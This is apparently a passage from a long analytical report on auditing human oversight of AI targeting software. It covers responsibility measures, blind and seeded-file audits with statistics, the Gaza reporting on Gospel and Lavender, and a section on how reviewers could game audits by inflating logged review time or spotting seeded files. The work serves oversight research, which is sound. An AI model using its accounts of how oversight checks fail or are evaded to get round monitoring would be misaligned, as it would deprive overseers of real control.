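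Douer and Meyer predict that future weapons will "almost certainly" outperform people at telling combatants from civilians. Armed forces would then have to choose between letting the machines act alone and limiting their use, because keeping a human involved would have no real effect. Their model doesn't support this prediction, though the choice would follow if it were true. A machine may be far better than a person at spotting a tank under camouflage but no better at working out why a man has moved house three times. Under the model, a reviewer with good independent evidence about that man would still have a large share in determining the outcome.

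### Two experiments with rectangles

Real people don't combine evidence perfectly, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated share of responsibility with the share measured from people's behaviour and the share they felt they had. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They learned after every item whether they had been right.

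Half of the participants did an easy version of the task (*d′* of 2.3) and half did a hard one (*d′* of 1), which made them good or poor detectors. Everyone worked with a good machine (*d′* of 2.3) and a poor one (*d′* of 1), for 100 items each. The first 50 items with each machine were mainly for learning. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had relied on the machine and whether they could have managed without it.

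In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two good machines. One was set to weigh missed defects against false alarms as the participants did. The other was set so strongly towards catching defects that it flagged 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also 65 per cent of the good ones.

| Participants | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
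|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69 per cent | 77 per cent | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12 per cent | 46 per cent | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87 per cent | 85 per cent | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47 per cent | 60 per cent | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good | 12 per cent | 43 per cent | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good but overeager | 73 per cent | 85 per cent | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This shows that the model put the conditions in nearly the right order, but not that it got the amounts right. When poor detectors worked with a good machine, they kept almost four times the share they should have. They also lost points by doing so. Their sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute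 this to overconfidence.

People relied too little on a good machine here. Critics of targeting software fear the opposite, but this result offers little reassurance.

Unlike reviewers in a targeting cell, participants could accept or reject an item with one click, had no superior to please and got immediate feedback.

How much participants felt in charge matched what they had done quite closely (correlation 0.94). But in the statistical analysis, that feeling depended mainly on how good they thought the machine was, and less on how much they had contributed. Asking officers whether they feel in charge is therefore a poor substitute for checking the log.

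### One strike instead of an average

An average over thousands of decisions can't show how much one officer contributed to one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for single cases, one for the information behind a decision and one for the decision itself.

The paper's numerical example fits the van driver. Suppose one candidate in five is a fighter, and the software flags the driver. Based on the software alone, the probability that he is a fighter is 72 per cent. The officer has separate evidence, perhaps a patrol's report that he was unloading bread, and based on that alone the probability is 1 per cent. The best estimate using both is 8 per cent.

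The first measure compares how far this combined estimate lies from each of the separate ones. Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the software's and 0.16 from the officer's:

human share of the information = 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 79 per cent

The officer supplied most of the information that mattered, even though the software is the better detector on average.

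The second measure is how reasonable the decision was. In the paper's example, a correct decision scores 10 points, attacking the wrong man scores −10 and missing a fighter scores −20. If the probability that the man is a fighter is 8 per cent, rejecting the file scores 7.6 points on average and approving it −8.4. Rejecting is therefore rated 100 per cent reasonable and approving almost zero. The software turns out to have been right, but rejecting the file was still entirely reasonable on the evidence.

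The two measures are most useful together. The information measure assumes that people combine evidence perfectly, so an officer who had the patrol's report and approved the strike anyway would also score 79 per cent on it. The same officer would score almost zero on reasonableness, and the two scores together suggest that the officer had good evidence and didn't use it.

The reasonableness score depends on the size of the points as well as their proportions. If an auditor divided every value by 100, approving the strike would score 85 per cent, although nothing about the case had changed. Reporting the expected values themselves is therefore safer. The calculation also requires somebody to put a number on a civilian's death.

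### Where the share misleads

Reviewers who investigate every file from scratch and agree with a good system 99 per cent of the time have a share of 8 per cent. Reviewers who approve whatever they see and occasionally reject a file to keep up appearances have the same share, because the formula uses only the pattern of decisions, which is the same for both groups.

Random dissent, by contrast, raises the human share. Reviewers who tossed a coin for every candidate would have a share of 100 per cent, because nobody could predict their decisions from the machine's output. A headquarters could also raise the share by buying worse software. In the first experiment, the good detectors' share rose from 60 to 85 per cent when they switched to the poor machine. A commander who set a target for the human share would therefore be rewarding random decisions and poor software, so the auditor should always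 read the share alongside the reviewers' sensitivity.

The calculation also assumes stable conditions. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that learning, fatigue or a change in the system can make the result unreliable, and they suggest recalculating it at intervals to see whether it settles. In a war it may never settle, because engineers retrain the software, commanders change thresholds and large numbers of people move. Suppose reviewers depart from the advice in 20 per cent of cases in the first month and 1 per cent in the second, with the same number of candidates in each. The human's share is 72 per cent in the first month and 8 per cent in the second, but pooling the two months gives 48 per cent, which describes neither. Using shorter periods avoids this problem, but each period contains fewer cases, so the estimate is less certain. With 10 departures in 1,000 decisions, the true share could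 plausibly be from about 4 to 13 per cent.

### What people would have decided alone

A comparison with unaided decisions can separate real agreement from deference. The auditor takes a set of candidates, hides the software's advice and score from one group of reviewers, shows them to another, and assigns the files at random. The decisions in such a test need not affect any real attack. Here are two invented cells, each with 1,000 candidates, half of them recommended:

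| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the advice when reviewers see it | 10 | 10 |
| Human share | 8 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Departures when the advice is hidden | 20 | 300 |
| Decisions that the advice changed | At least 10 | At least 290 |
| Disagreements that survive seeing the advice | At most 10 of 20 | At most 10 of 300 |

In the first cell, reviewers mostly reach the software's conclusions on their own. In the second, they would have disagreed with the software 300 times, but seeing its advice eliminated nearly all of those disagreements.

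The influence criterion for displacement is based on how often reviewers keep their own disagreements with the software after seeing its advice. Their judgement is central if they keep most of these disagreements and peripheral if they keep few. It has been displaced if reviewers kept many more when human analysts made the recommendations. Auditors can run the same test on old files from that period, hiding the analysts' recommendations from one group of reviewers.

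The second cell fails the criterion, but its decisions may have improved. If the software is much better than the reviewers, they should defer to it in most disagreements, as the students with the hard task should have. Determining whether the advice corrected the reviewers' mistakes or caused new ones requires files whose correct answers are known.

The group without advice should also work from the original video and reports. If its members read a file that software assembled, they still depend on the software's selection of evidence, and the test will underestimate the software's influence. If there are too few reviewers for two groups, each reviewer can record a provisional decision before seeing the advice. As in the West Point experiment, however, this may make people look less deferential than they are at work.

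### Blame without influence

The officer who signs every approval may be held responsible for all of them while having an 8 per cent share in the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this kind of mismatch after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

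Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

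Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They had a large effect on the outcome, since the plant might have recovered on its own if they had left the pumps on. But they did not control the information they acted on. A calculation of their share would leave this out unless it counted the misleading readings as part of the machine's output.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, looked for the same mismatch in an Israeli cheese factory. When an alert indicates that one of 30 milk tanks is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert a month is false, because a faulty sensor registers a full tank as empty, and roughly 3,900 are true. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to check an empty one costs about 750 in lost production. Even an operator who suspects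 a false alert should flush the tank, because the alert is still 99.8 per cent likely to be true. Since the operator should flush the tank either way, the calculated human share is zero.

The researchers then told five people at the factory about an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought this person bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and two managers and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Douer and colleagues see a risk that managers will blame people for rightly trusting a machine.

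The researchers acknowledge that five opinions are only anecdotal evidence. The managers also had a point, because the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation considered only obeying or making the 15-minute climb. An average share of zero doesn't prove that a check would have been useless in this case, or in the case where a reviewer could have telephoned the patrol.

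Larger studies disagree about how common the mismatch is. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. But *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found no special tendency to blame humans. Across its three studies, 628 participants responded to short scenarios about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines about equally.

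That finding may be less reassuring in a targeting cell, because the norms there apply mostly to people. If standing orders require an officer to verify every target but the queue allows only 72 seconds for each, the officer will break that norm repeatedly. Anyone who assigns blame by asking who broke the rules will then blame the officer first.

A low share does not in itself excuse the reviewer, since a reviewer who never opens the video will also have one. Comparing the measured share with the calculated share, which assumes good use of the reviewer's own evidence, helps to explain why it is low. If the calculated share is 50 per cent and the measured share is 8 per cent, the reviewer left evidence unused, and an inquiry should ask whether the cause was carelessness, pressure or lack of time. If both are 8 per cent, the people who designed the process gave the reviewer almost nothing to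 contribute, and the inquiry should start with them.

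## How to audit a targeting cell for displaced judgement

An auditor has to run several tests on the same cell and look for an explanation that fits all the results, because no single test is enough. A low human share could mean that reviewers were careless, rushed or short of evidence. The auditor also can't infer from ample review time that anyone used it, or from a good catch rate who chose the files.

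### Five criteria side by side

The last column of this table separates published ideas from synthesis, meaning measures combined from several sources and not yet tested as a set.

| Criterion | What to record | What points to displacement | Innocent explanation to exclude | Published or synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origination and independent evidence | Who or what first proposed each target, which sources the reviewer opened, which candidates never got a file | Software starts most files, and reviewers rarely look outside the system | Reviewers investigated each proposal from scratch | Davidovic published the underlying test of explanation; the measures are synthesis |
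| Time | Human minutes spent on each target at every step, by role | Reviewers have less time than that kind of target needs, and used to have enough | Targets became easier, or earlier human work is still current | A NATO research group published time as a dimension of control; the way of setting a minimum is synthesis |
| Error correction | Decisions on flawed files and on sound ones | Reviewers tell the two apart less well than before | The flaws became harder to spot | Signal detection theory is published; the comparison with a baseline is synthesis |
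| Reach of earlier judgement | Who set each limit or threshold, when, and with what error figures | Nobody with authority considered this kind of case, or the decision is out of date | Someone did consider it but left no record | The case for control in advance is published; the four conditions are synthesis |
| Influence | Decisions made with and without the software's advice | Reviewers give up most of their disagreements, and kept more when humans advised them | The advice led reviewers to evidence that they checked and found convincing | Douer and Meyer published the human share; the test of surviving disagreements is synthesis |

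Adding the five results into a single score would be a mistake because they measure different things. Origination, independent evidence and time show whether reviewers had a chance to exercise judgement, while error correction and influence show whether they exercised it. The reach of earlier judgement shows whether someone had already made the decision, in which case a brief final review may be harmless.

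The rule for reaching a verdict is also synthesis. Auditors should find displacement if reviewers do clearly worse than the baseline on error correction or influence, the innocent explanation fails, and no earlier human decision settled that kind of case. Software can also take over the separate decision of which targets come up for review, even when reviewers do well on everything else. Only the origination tests can detect that.

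*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using the system should treat it as if it operated autonomously. The paper deals mainly with civilian decisions, such as those about benefits and policing. A headquarters that followed the same advice could no longer defend its software by citing the signatures on the files.

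### Baseline and log

The best time to start an audit is before the software arrives, because auditors can then run every test on reviewers who have never used it. The baseline from these tests should end when staff first use the software, which may be months before its official introduction. It also has to cover targets and strikes comparable to those reviewed later with the software.

Auditors who arrive after the software is in use can estimate a baseline by having current reviewers judge old files without it. But those reviewers may have lost skills since the software came. If so, they would do worse on the files than their predecessors did, which would make the baseline too low and lead the audit to understate the change. If the cell has never worked without software, it has no earlier baseline, and the auditors would need a small team to do the same work without it. Comparing that team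 with the cell can show what the software changes, but not how the cell worked in the past.

The log has to identify the software version behind each recommendation. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether a catch rate fell because the reviewers changed or because the software did. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices from the University of Southern Denmark, compares such records to the black boxes in airliners. They could be sent continuously to a remote data store, and could document events during use or the viewpoints of the people involved. Remote storage also helps prevent tampering if the cell can't edit it.

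In remarks for informal UN exchanges that June, Bode (2026) also asked for channels through which staff can share knowledge and report concerns and risks across the chain of command. An auditor should read the messages sent through these channels alongside the log. For example, a reviewer who approved a file at 09:44 may have written to a superior at 09:50 that nobody can check phone attributions any more.

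### Judging a sample blind

Every week, an auditor from outside the cell draws 25 finished case files at random, including those that reviewers rejected or let expire. The auditor removes the software's label, score and recommendation from each file. A reviewer who hasn't seen the case gets the original video and reports, and writes down a decision and the reason for it. The auditor then shows the reviewer the software's output, and the reviewer makes a final decision. After 12 weeks, the auditor has 300 pairs of decisions.

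Careful officers also disagree with each other, so a second reviewer should judge some of the same files blind. If two unaided reviewers differ on 20 per cent of files, a 20 per cent rate of disagreement with the software is not evidence that the software is unusually bad or that the reviewers are unusually independent.

Some of these files will concern people the force has already killed. If a blind reviewer would have rejected such a file, that result may be evidence of an unlawful attack. The auditors need to agree before the audit starts who will receive such results, because a commander who expects accusations has a strong reason to keep the audit small.

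### Seeding flawed files

A seeded test case needs a flaw that a reviewer could find with the evidence available. The video might contradict the label, or the phone might belong to the target's cousin. Before the test, officers outside the cell should agree that each file is flawed. Auditors should use an exercise or a copy of the system with no connection to weapons, because a test file approved on a live network could lead to a strike on a real address.

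EDPS describes a similar 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience. Targeting reviewers may behave differently in an exercise because they know that nobody will die.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 60 flawed files. The catch rate *p* is 50 per cent, and for *n* files the usual approximation for its 95 per cent interval is:

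*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 60, the margin is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 63 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many files, or 240.

Comparing two periods is harder than measuring one. If reviewers caught 42 of 60 flawed files before the software was introduced and 30 of 60 afterwards, the catch rate fell by 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 37 points. The auditor can say that reviewers probably got worse, but not precisely by how much. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, the auditor would need about 350 flawed files from each period.

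Estimates for smaller groups are even less precise. If the 60 files are split equally between distinction, proportionality and precautions, each has only 20, and if reviewers catch 10 of those, the interval is about 27 to 73 per cent. A single reviewer who sees six flawed files and catches three could have a true detection rate from 12 to 88 per cent, which is too uncertain to justify disciplining or promoting an officer. The formula also assumes that results are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few weak reviewers account for most of the misses.

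The share of flawed files also matters, because if half the files are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious of all of them. Including 60 flawed files in a set of 1,200 gives a flaw rate of 5 per cent, which is probably closer to ordinary work. At 15 minutes a file, ten reviewers working 600 minutes a day would need three days to review the set. The auditor also has to confirm that a sample of the other files is sound, so that the audit can measure how often reviewers reject good ones.

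### Interviews and repeats

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose three measures for laboratory tests. They ask people whether they felt in control, check whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and ask afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The check on expertise, time and awareness is the most useful to an auditor, since Douer and Meyer's students felt in charge largely according to how good they thought the machine was.

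Interviews can also uncover decisions that the log doesn't record. An interviewer could ask a reviewer about the last file they wanted to reject but approved, and what happened next. Reviewers who approved a file because rejecting it seemed riskier for their careers are unlikely to admit this to their commander, so the interviewer should come from outside the chain of command.

All these results can go out of date, and Boardman and McNeish want debriefs to continue throughout a system's life. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, calls for a published rule on when an updated, retrained or replaced model needs a new legal review. It cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a case where the supplier changed while doctrine was still developing.

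A change of tempo should also trigger a new audit, though this recommendation is my own synthesis. If each reviewer's daily load rises from 12 files in May to 20 in June, May's catch rate is a poor guide to June's, even if the software is identical. A short seeded exercise after each change and a full audit twice a year might be feasible. Collecting five flawed files a week would be less disruptive, but reaching 60 would take 12 weeks. If a new model arrived every month, the result would mix three versions.

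### A cell where the indicators disagree

In this invented cell, half the files concern buildings and half concern people, both before and after the software arrives. Before it arrives, files on buildings and files on people give the same results on every test. The cell still has ten reviewers, with 6,000 minutes a day between them.

| | Before, all files | After, all files | After, buildings | After, people |
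|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files per day | 40 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| First proposed by software | None | 80 per cent | 67 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Reviewer used an independent source | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Average review time | 150 minutes | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time needed | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 20 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Flawed files rejected | 36 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
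| Sound files rejected | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Earlier judgement met the four conditions | Not applicable | In part | Yes | No |
| Disagreements kept after seeing advice | 48 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The commander could defend the cell using the second column, which shows that reviewers still have more time than they need on average and catch the same number of flawed files as before. A critic could reply, also accurately, that software now starts four out of five files and that reviewers stand by far fewer of their disagreements.

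The averages combine an improvement for buildings with a decline for people. For buildings, the software puts recent images side by side, and reviewers use them to catch more flaws than before. For people, it supplies a score based on phone records that reviewers seldom check. Reviewers now catch 30 per cent of flaws in these cases, down from 60, and have ten minutes less than the task needs.

The auditors still have to rule out the innocent explanations. They give the 30 new flawed files about people to experienced officers working without the software, who catch 19, so the flaws haven't become harder to spot. The reviewers abandoned 27 disagreements about people, but according to the log they opened the underlying phone records in only two of those cases, so new evidence didn't persuade them in most of the others. An earlier decision hadn't settled these cases either, because the commander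 approved the score threshold before half the city moved.

The auditors conclude that the software has displaced human judgement about whether people are lawful targets, but not about whether buildings are. The influence result makes this conclusion fairly secure. The estimated fall in the catch rate for people is less precise, with an interval of about 6 to 54 points. For buildings, the auditors still need to test candidates that the software ranked low before they can say that people decide which buildings are considered.

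Splitting the results was reasonable here because the auditors had planned it. If they had tried 30 different splits after seeing the data, they would probably have found a group with alarming results by chance.

Evidence of displacement doesn't show whether the cell makes more mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of files about people were wrong before the software and 4 per cent are wrong now. Reviewers used to approve 40 per cent of the wrong files and now approve 70 per cent. Wrong approvals have therefore fallen from 4 to 2.8 per cent of all files about people. But the cell now handles three times as many of these files, so wrong approvals have risen from about 0.8 to 1.7 a day.

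### What others have proposed

NATO's research group on meaningful human control published its findings in December 2025 in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* says the report presents 17 approaches, covering areas such as technical design, situational awareness and training.

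Boardman and McNeish describe the group's six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. The group also drafted requirements that engineers could put in a contract. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project must fill in. No single number would suit both missile defence and a planned strike, but leaving the value open means the organisation buying the system has to do the hardest part. Like Amoroso and colleagues' condition for decision support, the requirements describe what people are able to do, not what they actually do.

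The AutoPractices toolkit contains 54 practices that 49 specialists helped to compile through surveys, interviews and workshops. The practices cover a system's life from the decision to build it until its retirement. For example, commanders could slow the tempo or have several operators review a decision. The toolkit recommends continuous testing with independent audits, and warns against trusting vendors' claims too readily or merely following a checklist. It also notes that documentation doesn't reduce risk by itself. But it sets no minimum review time or catch rate, so two headquarters could both claim to follow it while working very differently.

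The Cove's article is closest to an officer's actual problem. At 02:47 a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's software with a confidence score of 0.94. There are 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article offers five draft procedures:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each one.
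- Staff flag recommendations based on doubtful data or a recently updated model.
- A second authority must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five set questions.
- The unit reviews AI-derived strikes afterwards and keeps the records.

Reading out the score would improve the log, but a commander can repeat "zero point nine four" without thinking about the target. The legal officer's opening question is much better because the commander has to say whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Another question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds, and an auditor could use the answers to list missing evidence. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer.

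The second authority helps only if they judge independently. Two reviewers who each catch half of the flawed files would together catch 75 per cent if their misses were unrelated, but only 50 per cent if the second always follows the first.

| | NATO group's draft requirements | AutoPractices toolkit | The Cove's procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origination and independent evidence | Information to understand the situation | Cross-checking with other intelligence | A direct question about evidence independent of the AI |
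| Time | Required, but no figure | Slower tempo, but no figure | A limit on the delay that a second authority may cause |
| Error correction | User tests, with measures left to each project | Tests on unusual and ambiguous cases | No test of catch rates |
| Earlier judgement | Limits on time, area and behaviour | Covered in most detail | Flags for recent updates and doubtful data |
| Influence | No measure | Training on automation bias, but no measure | No measure |

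There is little evidence from practice. Van Diggelen, who belonged to the NATO group, and colleagues tried some of their methods with eight soldiers, who worked with unarmed robots in a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. Several said that human control mattered but shouldn't require them to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. This was early feedback on a design for search and rescue, so it can't show whether the methods would detect displaced judgement in targeting.

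According to the AutoPractices toolkit, armed forces already apply many of its recommendations to other military systems. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the current work on the toolkit as dissemination. The Cove's author presents the five procedures as examples and asks readers which one their unit would try before its next exercise.

### Gaming the audit

A minimum viewing time is easy to evade. If the rule is ten minutes, a reviewer can open six files at 09:00 and approve all six at 09:10, and the log will record an hour of review. An auditor can catch this by adding up the logged minutes, since ten reviewers with 600 minutes each can't honestly log more than 6,000 in total. This won't catch a reviewer who opens one file at a time and doesn't read it. For that, the auditor can look for approvals clustered just after the ten-minute mark and for files in which the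 reviewer opened no evidence, though a reviewer can still play a video without watching it.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an American position that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any, even with control over every aspect of the weapon. Time logs can't reliably detect reflexive approval, so auditors have good reason to rely more on seeded files.

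Seeded files can give misleading results if they lack a serial number that real files carry, or if a commander warns the cell that auditors are coming. To find out whether reviewers can recognise seeded files, auditors can show them 20 seeded and 20 real ones and ask which are which. About 20 correct answers would be consistent with guessing, while 32 would mean that reviewers can often spot the seeded files. The auditors should also check the cell's pace. If it handles 120 files on a normal day and 70 a day during the audit, the catch rate only shows how well it performs at the slower pace.

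A headquarters can also choose a bad month as its baseline, which makes later results look like progress. So auditors should write down the baseline period, the sample sizes and the planned comparisons before they see any results.

### Delay, secrecy and access

An audit takes time that reviewers could spend on live files. Judging 300 files blind at 45 minutes each takes 225 hours, or more than two working days for a cell of ten. If a rocket launcher escapes during that time, people on the auditors' own side may die. Auditors can limit the disruption by using finished files and reviewers who are off rotation or from another headquarters. But outsiders may know the district less well, and their decisions may differ from the cell's for that reason alone.

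Secrecy is harder to deal with. The raw evidence may reveal an informant or an intercepted phone line, so whoever inspects it needs clearance. Even a catch rate can help an enemy who learns it. If reviewers rarely notice false phone attributions, the enemy could plant some and cause an attack on civilians.

Allies complicate access further. In The Cove's scenario, a partner's intelligence staff spent 16 hours building the picture of the target, and the commander had never met any of them. Australian auditors might have no right to see that staff's logs. Governments could agree on access before they share the software. Without access, auditors should report the affected criteria as unknown rather than as met.

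The cell's own officers could audit it most easily, but they would be judging themselves and their commander. Inspectors from another part of the armed forces would be more independent, especially if they reported to someone who isn't responsible for the number of targets struck. Legislators with security clearance, or experts they appoint, would be more independent still, though they might need help interpreting target files. The AutoPractices Project suggests that a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts review systems after use. Such a panel could work well if its members were allowed to choose the files.

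Outside researchers and the public will rarely see the files. A government could still publish the audit method, the number of flawed files and the share that reviewers caught, after a delay and without the details of each flaw. Outsiders couldn't verify the figures, but they could see whether the sample was large enough and whether the audit had a baseline, which they can't do if the government says only that an officer approved every strike.

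## What the public record shows in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The governments fighting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine don't appear to have published catch rates or review logs, so outsiders have to apply the criteria to leaks, press statements and a few official figures. These sources are better evidence of where targets came from than of how carefully anyone checked those targets.

### Gaza: how quickly the targets came

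The Israeli military has used at least two programs to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social media and recommends targets such as tunnels and rocket sites. Lavender gives each person a score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The news site +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Gospel in late 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people.

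The best-known figure for Gospel's output comes from Aviv Kohavi, who said in 2023, just after retiring as chief of staff, that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, which is 730 times as many. Common Dreams reported that an unnamed source gave +972 the same two numbers. Tal Mimran, who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave a similar baseline in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), saying that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. All three may be repeating one internal briefing, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. It also isn't clear what any of them counted as a target.

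Mimran's figures work out at 60 to 120 officer-days per target. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock early in the war. If they produced 100 targets a day, each target took about three soldier-days. That would be at least 95 per cent less time, but still a lot of it. Nobody has published how much of that time the soldiers spent judging targets.

The military's claims about Gospel are hard to interpret. On 2 November 2023, 27 days into the war, it announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 444 a day. At Kohavi's rate, Gospel would have produced only 2,700 of them. Either the system was running much faster by then, or "helped" also covers targets that analysts had put on the list years earlier. The historian Adam Raz calculated that Israel was hitting roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. That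 would be 2,880 a day, so his figure can only describe short bursts.

Still, the military doesn't deny that software proposed targets on a large scale. It has acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The pressure to produce targets is also fairly clear. The Post's sources said the prepared list of targets ran low and the military turned to Gospel to keep up the pace of the war. One of +972's sources compared the work to a factory.

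### Twenty seconds, and what they were for

The most serious allegations concern Lavender. +972 and Local Call spoke to six intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Progressive Hub's repost of their article. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

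As many as 37,000 Palestinians were on the list, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the reporter, Yuval Abraham. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of them were there by mistake. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

What the reviewers checked matters more than how long they took. Checking that the target is a man can catch a file in which the software has attached a woman's phone to a fighter's name, but not the file of the van driver with his cousin's calls, because he is a man too. If this was the only check, reviewers were no more likely to reject a man listed by mistake than one listed correctly. Their sensitivity on those files was then zero, and extra minutes would have improved it only if they had used the time to check something else.

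The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The 20-second figure may describe an officer's final approval after an analyst had finished, or a different unit or week, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But given the Post's range, 20 seconds can't be taken as the typical review time for the whole campaign.

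The Post's evidence on Lavender is mostly about corroboration, whereas discussion of the system often centres on the score needed to put someone on the list. Two people said that, at the start of the war, the number of pieces of human intelligence required to validate a Lavender prediction fell from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought that cutting the work in half was "okay, because it's war", but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

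The score matters more when names need less corroboration. If every name needs two independent human sources, a low threshold mostly wastes analysts' time, because they will discard many of the extra names. If names need no corroboration, whoever sets the threshold decides who is a target.

The Post also describes the pre-war procedure, which gives a baseline that is rare in this subject. Analysts had to confirm a proposed target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. If the testimony is right, people later approved some strikes with far less independent evidence than the same organisation used to require.

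The war makes it hard to isolate Lavender's effect in this comparison. The new practice began after the attack of 7 October 2023, when the prepared targets were running out, and a military without Lavender might have relaxed its rules too. Lavender also existed before the two-source rule changed, so the software alone didn't remove the check. Commanders removed it, and the software let them keep attacking people at a high rate without it.

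### What the Israeli military says

The military's replies make several claims, one of which is about what the software is. In a statement that appears in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the military denied using an AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" and described its systems as information management tools that help analysts. That is hard to reconcile with what three people told the Post, which is that Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. The two sides may be using "identify" differently, since a score that an analyst must confirm is arguably not an identification.

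The military also says that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, and an intelligence official told the Post that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation. Both statements describe procedure, so they can be true alongside everything the soldiers said about how the rules were applied in practice.

The military also says that the tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. That may be right for some uses. Image recognition that compares years of satellite photographs could well find a buried rocket launcher more reliably than a tired analyst. But the military hasn't published error rates with and without the tools, and an internal audit that two former leaders described to the Post found that some Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang.

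Outside analysts have struggled with the conflict between the accounts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the allegations with the military's version. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reflects a change in its author's position. After the first reports on Gospel, the author had argued that such a system played a more limited role in the targeting cycle. Later reports on Lavender challenged many of those assumptions, and the article concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

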